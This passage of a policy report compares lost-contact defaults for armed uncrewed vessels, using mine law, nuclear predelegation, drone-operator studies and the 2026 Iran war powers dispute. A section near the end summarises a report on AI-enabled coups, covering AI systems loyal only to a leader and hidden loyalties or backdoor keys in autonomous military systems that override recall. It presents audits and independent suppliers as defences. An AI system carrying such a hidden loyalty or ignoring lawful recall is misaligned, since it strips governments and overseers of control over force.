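Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. This can be live supervision or control through limits that people set in advance. A vessel with a fixed area, target list and end date could comply without hearing from anyone, so the policy is compatible with either default.

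The clearest rule about lost control is much older and applies to mines. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bars unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. In this report's terms, that is an authorization period of at most one hour, with disarming as the expiry action. The duty is less strict for anchored contact mines. They must become harmless if they break loose, and governments promise to do their utmost to make them harmless within a limited time. The convention covers the mines but not the vessel that lays them, and its wording doesn't extend to modern mines that detect a ship's magnetism or sound. But it sets a specific time limit for unanchored mines, and the current texts on autonomous weapons set none.

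| Text | Time limit | Duty to stop on silence | Duty to be recallable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense directive, 2012 | Yes, for each engagement | Only after an engagement overruns. Semi-autonomous weapons could not pick new targets | Operators can deactivate functions |
| Department of Defense directive, 2023 | Yes, for each engagement, with a limit on area | Only after an engagement overruns its limits | Operators can deactivate functions |
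| White House memorandum, 2026 | No | No | Implied by "controllability" |
| Senate committee bill, 2026 | Indirectly, through the directive's review process | No, but it requires fail-safe manual control | Yes, though "termination" is open to interpretation |
| UN expert group, 2023 | Yes, when necessary | No | Proposed in the talks |
| Chinese position, 2018 and 2022 | No | No | Yes, at any time |
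| British policy, 2022 | Optional | No | Only if control depends on live supervision |
| Hague Convention VIII, 1907 | One hour for drifting contact mines | Yes, in effect, for those mines | No |

### Who could write a rule for missions

The Pentagon may soon have an office that could set a common default for lost contact. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo with deadlines of 7 January for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operations. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress. If Congress doesn't act, the defense secretary would delegate powers he already has, under the memo's fallback plan.

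The Senate committee's version of the command would be responsible for doctrine and the use of autonomous systems in operations, so it would be a natural place to decide what a vessel should do when it loses contact. The mission in the Pentagon's memo is mostly to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly. Building them quickly makes the decision more urgent, because a default is easier to change in a design than in several hundred finished vessels. At present, different services and commanders can choose different defaults, so if two American vessels on the same patrol lost the same satellite link, one could continue its mission while the other stopped. An officer who needed to stop both during a ceasefire would have to know which default each vessel had.

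## Which default gives political leaders more control

Governments want their nuclear weapons always to work when a lawful authority orders their use, and never to work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma. An article in War on the Rocks explains why the two aims conflict. Deterrence is usually thought to require that retaliation be certain, even after a surprise attack, while political control requires that nobody can use a weapon by accident or without permission. A lock that blocks an unauthorized launch will also block an authorized one if the code doesn't arrive.

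A false abort is a failure of Feaver's "always", and a false continuation is a failure of his "never". The second failure is less obvious because "never" refers to use without a lawful order, and a vessel that mines a strait on day 24, four days after its government changed its mind, does have a lawful order. Much of the argument about political control depends on whether that order still carries authority. Supporters of continue-unless-recalled can say that an order stands until someone revokes it. Supporters of positive control can answer that an order no longer expresses anyone's authority if the government would withdraw it but can't reach the vessel.

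Governments also differ in who can use the weapons without asking. Under assertive control, leaders keep that ability at the top until late in a crisis. Under delegative control, they give it to lower commanders early, sometimes in peacetime. Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* describes this choice and the always/never balance as the two standard ways of classifying nuclear command systems. (Confusingly, nuclear scholars often use "positive control" for the "always" half of the balance, whereas SAC used it for its turn-back rule.)

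For a vessel with no crew, the two defaults correspond only loosely to assertive and delegative control. Positive control requires repeated consent from headquarters, but it is assertive only if political leaders hold the go signal. If a duty officer sends it every morning, the leaders have delegated the choice to that officer. Continue-unless-recalled resembles delegation, but there is no captain to receive the authority, so the vessel follows an order written weeks earlier.

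States move between the two postures as their fear of a sudden attack rises and falls. A navy might similarly want positive control in quiet times and continue-unless-recalled in a crisis, but it can't radio that change to a vessel that has lost contact, so it would have to write the switch into the orders before departure. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives a reason to be careful with such switches. He argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes nuclear use more likely, even if neither side crosses the other's red lines.

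### Choosing the mission again

Under positive control, a mission continues only if someone keeps authorizing it. Suppose a government falls on day 10 of a patrol and the opposition takes office on a promise to end the conflict. If the new ministers control the go signal, they can stop every vessel by not sending it. They don't have to find out which vessels are at sea, what their orders are or who has the recall codes. Under continue-unless-recalled, they must learn that a mission exists before they can recall it, and they are least likely to know about the most secret ones.

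If the cabinet is evenly split over laying the mines, the mission lapses under positive control and goes ahead under continue-unless-recalled. Renewal also creates a record, so an inquiry could see who signed on day 21. Under continue-unless-recalled, the last signature might belong to a minister who left office two weeks earlier.

A government's inaction is a poor guide to what it wants. Under positive control, new ministers who are still choosing their staff may send no signal, and so end a blockade they would have kept. In a divided cabinet, a few opponents could stop a mission that most of their colleagues support, simply by delaying the meeting. These outcomes are acceptable to someone who thinks force should need continuing agreement, but not to someone who thinks a lawful decision should bind until a majority reverses it.

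A mission that requires renewal will also continue if officers keep renewing it out of habit during the change of government. The new ministers then can't end it by doing nothing. They have to find the officers and tell them to stop, which is still easier than reaching a submerged vessel.

### Orders that survive silence

Political control also means that a government's decisions take effect. If a cabinet lawfully decides to close a strait, neither an enemy with a jammer nor one of the government's own officers should be able to reverse the decision.

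Under positive control, an officer who opposes the mission can quietly end it by suppressing the go signal, because the loss looks like bad reception. If the vessel already misses 5 percent of its signals and one miss ends the mission, nobody has much reason to suspect him. A three-day authorization period makes this harder, because losing three daily signals in a row would look suspicious. Under continue-unless-recalled, an officer who favors the mission could suppress the recall instead. Either default gives power to people who can suppress messages, but they can use it only to end the mission under positive control and only to prolong it under continue-unless-recalled.

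Eisenhower accepted an arrangement in which his authorization stayed in force even if commanders could not hear from him, because a Soviet attack might have killed him or cut him off before he could order a response. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), he approved instructions in late 1959 that let top commanders use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies. He had started in the mid-1950s with weapons for the air defense of American territory, and later supported broader instructions covering other kinds of attack.

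A 1957 draft of the instructions, summarized in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited commanders to necessary weapons and military targets and required them to report any use to the president immediately. Much of the final text for SAC is still secret, but the legible parts of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* cover a case in which the United States has suffered a nuclear attack, officers have confirmed it by procedures the president approved, and nobody can reach the Joint Chiefs.

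Eisenhower's administration also kept the option of recalling its forces. In *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the commander to warn the crews of his retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching the target area. If the president had turned out to be alive, he could have tried to call them back, but crews who missed the message would have continued.

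According to a chapter of *Understanding Cyber Conflict*, leaders would much prefer not to authorize action in advance "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used", but they do so because the alternative may be no response at all. That reasoning is strong when the enemy's first move could destroy the government, but weaker for a minelayer outside a strait if the government will still be there to decide on day 25 of its mission.

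Another difference is that Eisenhower delegated to a few senior people who could assess the situation and decline to act, which an order stored in a vessel can't do. His instructions were still in force in the early 1960s, so John F. Kennedy inherited them, and the public saw no documentary evidence of them until 1998. Eisenhower had preserved his own authority, but an advance order that nobody has to renew can outlast the leader who gave it, and voters and legislators may not know it exists.

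### Who holds the signal

Both cases assume that authorized people control the signals. A small group that wanted to use the vessels against the lawful government's wishes might seize the go signal, block the recall or write the original orders. The default affects each of these methods differently.

| What the group controls | Under positive control | Under continue-unless-recalled |
|---|---|---|
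| The go signal | It can keep unwanted missions running, but must send renewals | It gains little after the vessels have sailed |
| The route of the recall | It gains little, because missions end when their periods do | It can keep unwanted missions running by stopping a message |
| The original orders | Its missions end unless it also controls renewal or set a very long period | Its missions run until someone discovers and recalls them |

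Suppose a few officers seize the headquarters that sends the go signal while 24 vessels are at sea with three-day authorization periods. To keep the vessels going for another two weeks, the officers have to send at least five rounds of renewals, so they must hold the building, the keys and the transmitter for most of that time. This gives loyal forces a chance to retake the headquarters. But if the vessels accept only the go signal, the lawful government can't stop the vessels while the officers hold out. A navy that uses positive control therefore also needs a recall signal, with the key kept by different people in a different building.

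Blocking a recall is easier, because one person at a relay station could misroute it and claim it was a mistake. The lawful government can resend the order by another route if it notices, but a submerged vessel may not send an acknowledgment for days, so the failure could go unnoticed.

The group that wrote the original orders might have held power lawfully. A defense minister who expects to be dismissed tomorrow could send vessels out tonight with orders for the next 28 days. Under continue-unless-recalled, the vessels would follow his policy for almost a month after his authority ended. Positive control would limit this to three days, provided he couldn't also lengthen that period to 28 days or name his friends as signers. Whoever can change those settings has more power than whoever sends the daily signal, so a navy should require outside approval to change them.

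Positive control doesn't help against a leader who should have left office but hasn't, because he can still send the go signal. A signing key that expires with his term would be a partial remedy, since the vessels would then reject his signals even if his staff still obeyed him. It wouldn't help if he postponed the election or lost power early.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers such seizures on a larger scale. According to the report's online summary, also called *AI-enabled coups*, even dictators today rely on other people, because they need personnel to use military force and civil servants to govern. Leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to them. Alternatively, the heads of an AI project could give systems such as autonomous military robots a loyalty hidden from customers.

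Comparing bombers with uncrewed vessels illustrates the first risk. A B-52 carried a crew of six, so anyone who wanted to misuse 24 of them had to persuade or deceive 144 people, any of whom might have refused. One person with the key might be able to misuse 24 uncrewed vessels. The Forethought report forecasts danger from AI that surpasses top human experts, and it has no actual AI-enabled coup to draw on. But even a simple program that obeys any correctly signed message removes the crew's chance to refuse.

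A secret loyalty would defeat either default. If a manufacturer hid a second key in the software, the vessel could ignore both the recall and the expiry of its authorization period on the manufacturer's command. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) recommends auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A navy could apply the second idea within a single vessel by having one company build the mission software and another build the timer that cuts power to the weapons, so that a conspiracy would have to include people at both companies.

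### Two offices to renew, either one to stop

Requiring two keys to permit force but only one to stop it would guard against a stolen key. If the keys belonged to different offices, it would also guard against a captured office. For example, the defense ministry and the head of government's office might both have to sign each go signal, while either could send a recall.

Nuclear policy has a related debate about whether one person should be able to order an attack. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, sketches a framework for how concentrated that authority should be, covering all nine nuclear states and American proposals for reform. Requiring a second signature is more practical for a vessel with a three-day authorization period than for a nuclear decision, which may allow only minutes for a second opinion.

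Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that hostile people control any given office during a patrol, and that controlling one office doesn't help them control another. If a single office decides whether the mission continues, there is a 2 percent chance that they can force it to continue and the same chance that they can stop it. If two offices must both sign for the mission to continue, the chance of a forced continuation falls to 0.04 percent, but the chance of a hostile stop rises to about 4 percent. The reduction in forced continuations depends heavily on the offices being independent. If the same general chose the staff of both, the chance of a forced continuation could stay close to 2 percent.

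The rule also stops more missions by accident. The earlier calculation for daily go signals assumed that headquarters always sent them. Suppose instead that each office fails to sign on 5 percent of days because of illness, a broken line or an argument, and that the vessel still misses 5 percent of the signals sent.

| Who must sign | Wanted missions stopped in 28 days, three-day period | Wanted missions stopped in 28 days, four-day period |
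|---|---|---|
| One office | 2% | 0.2% |
| Both offices | 6% | 0.9% |

Allowing a fourth day for signing more than offsets the added risk of a missed signature when two are required, but it lets a vessel act on outdated instructions for a day longer. A weekend or a political crisis could also keep an office from signing for several days in a row, in which case the extra day would help less.

The largest drawback may be political. If a mission needs signatures from two offices to continue, either office can withhold its signature until it gets something unrelated, such as money or a change in another policy. In a war, an enemy might also find it easier to destroy or intimidate one of two offices than the only one. A government could let the surviving office sign alone, but then a group that wanted to continue the mission could pretend that the other office had been destroyed. Naming deputies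 for each office is safer, because the vessel still needs two signatures.

Under continue-unless-recalled, the nearest equivalent is to require both offices to approve the original order and let either one recall the vessel. This is better than relying on a single office, but neither office can recall a vessel that can't receive messages. The worst arrangement is to require both offices to agree on a recall, because hostile people in one office could keep the vessel at sea by refusing.

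### Whether renewal stays a decision

Positive control gives leaders more control only if the person who signs actually makes the decision. Researchers who study drone operators have compared two ways of working that resemble the two defaults. In "management by consent", the software proposes an action and waits for approval. In "management by exception", it acts unless the operator objects.

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared management by consent, management by exception and manual control. Twelve participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones in a search for targets. The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 percent of the time for the rest, and nobody told them which version they had. Management by consent clearly outperformed the other two.

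Another experiment gave each operator four highly autonomous drones and a set of targets to destroy in a limited time. It tested four levels of automated help, at a fast and a slow pace of replanning. Management by exception, the highest level, did best on several measures, but drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often under it.

The two results differ on overall performance, and the second shows the trade-off more clearly. When operators could only veto, more got done, but they let more of the worst errors through. Cummings and Mitchell write that too much automation can erode operators' skills and their grasp of the situation, while too little can overload them with routine tasks.

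These experiments are weak evidence about a month-long patrol. The participants had a working link, supervised a few drones at once and judged whether a target was correct. An official renewing a patrol has to judge whether the government still wants it, perhaps after approving it 20 days in a row. Software was also much cruder in the 2000s, and someone supervising a modern system that is nearly always right would get even less practice at saying no.

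Renewing each mission daily would require 672 decisions for 24 vessels on 28-day patrols. At five minutes each, the decisions would take two hours a day, which no president will spend, so the work would pass to a junior officer. One broadcast that renews the whole fleet takes far less time but makes it easy to approve 24 missions without thinking about any of them.

Suppose a mission that needs daily renewal becomes unwanted on day 10 and is due to lay mines on day 24. The signer has 14 chances to notice. If the signer has a 50 percent chance of noticing each time, the mission will almost certainly stop. If the chance is 10 percent, all 14 renewals have a 23 percent chance of going through. The real risk is probably higher, since someone who overlooked the problem yesterday is likely to overlook it again today. If the signer has no chance of noticing, positive control has the same effect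 as continue-unless-recalled, except that it adds false aborts.

A navy can test whether officers check renewals before signing them. Airport security programs insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Headquarters could similarly block the transmitter, slip in renewals that an officer should refuse, and count how many the officer signs. Ministers could also decide once a week whether to continue the mission, with officers sending the daily signals during that week. The officers' signatures would then show that the vessel and the plan were in order, and the ministers' decision would show that the government still wanted the mission.

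### The War Powers Resolution and the 2026 Iran war

American law contains both defaults for the use of force. The War Powers Resolution, which Congress passed over President Richard Nixon's veto in 1973, requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. He must withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress authorizes the operation, with up to 30 more days if safe removal requires it. Congress can therefore end the deployment by doing nothing, as under positive control. The resolution also let the two chambers order a withdrawal, similar to a recall, at any time by a joint decision that the president couldn't veto.

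The Supreme Court weakened Congress's recall power in 1983, when it ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress can't bind the executive branch with a measure that never goes to the president for signature or veto. Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* explains that a binding order to withdraw now has to survive a veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers. Stopping a war against the president's wishes therefore takes more votes than authorizing one, which requires only a majority in Congress.

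The war with Iran tested both mechanisms. It began on 28 February 2026, and President Trump reported it to Congress on 2 March, so the 60 days ended on 1 May. Congress had not authorized the war by then, but the operation continued. On 1 May, Trump wrote that hostilities had "terminated" with the ceasefire of 7 April. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, points out that American forces were still blockading Iranian ports, which relies on the threat of force, and had fired on an Iranian ship on 19 April. A group of senators made the same objection in the Office of Senator Kelly's *Letter to OLC* (2026).

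Congress then attempted a recall. The House, which had rejected such measures earlier in the year, passed one by 215 votes to 208 on 3 June, according to The Week's *Will US Congress's rebuke of Trump affect the Iran war at all?* (2026). The Senate followed by 50 to 48 on 23 June, according to The Week's *Trump vs Congress* (2026). No such resolution had passed both chambers before. If the measure had been subject to a veto, an override with the same members voting would have needed 67 more votes in the House and 16 more in the Senate.

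Trump didn't comply. Fighting resumed on 7 July, and he sent Congress a new report dated 10 July. *Trump sends Congress formal notice Iran conflict has resumed* (Zengerle, 2026) says the administration sees that report as opening another 60-day window. Just Security's *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* calls this "salami-slicing" because it divides one war into several short ones, each with its own 60-day limit. Presidents of both parties have done it, starting with Ronald Reagan in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988.

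The second window ended in early September. On 24 September, another war powers resolution failed in the Senate despite support from four Republicans (ABC News, *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism*, 2026), and an advocacy group asked a court to declare the war unconstitutional. The war was still going on in late November. Democrats had just won both chambers, but Anderson (2026), in *Congress's Options for Ending the Iran War*, expects them to fall well short of the votes needed to override a veto.

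Neither mechanism ended the war. The president received the recall but didn't accept that it bound him. The time limit failed because the executive branch decided for itself what counted as hostilities, and so whether the clock was running. A vessel's time limit would have the same weakness if the commander who wanted the mission could pause or restart the timer. For the limit to work, the timer has to keep running through ceasefires and arguments, and only a new go signal from the proper authority should reset it.

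The time limit did have some effect. Anderson thinks that Trump adjusted the pace and scope of operations partly to appear to comply. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities" with Iran have "terminated"* reports that some Republicans were working on legislation to authorize the war as the deadline approached, which suggests that the deadline pushed them to address the question. Delay also helps a different side under each mechanism. In May, the House leadership postponed a vote on withdrawal (Anderson, 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*), which helped the war continue. If the time limit had been binding, opponents could have waited, and supporters would have needed a vote to continue the war.

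Reformers want the limit to be enforced automatically. Two bills from earlier Congresses, which Just Security supports reviving, would define hostilities, shorten the limit to 20 days and cut off money when it expires. Officials who kept spending would then break a separate law. The cutoff would be more like a lock on the weapon than an instruction the crew may interpret. A shorter limit would interfere with few emergencies, since 30 of the nearly 40 reported operations to meet a threat or protect or rescue people were over within two days.

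Uncrewed vessels could fall outside the War Powers Resolution more easily than crewed ships. In November 2025 a senior official defended American strikes on boats suspected of drug trafficking by arguing that the resolution covers operations that endanger American service members, whereas these strikes came mostly from drones launched at a safe distance. Just Security rejects that reading and notes that the administration had reported the first such strike under the resolution. If the reading prevailed, an armed vessel with nobody aboard could fight for months without starting the 60-day clock. Courts might not correct it either. Anderson thinks the people most likely to win the right to sue over an operation are the service members it directly affects, and an uncrewed vessel carries none.
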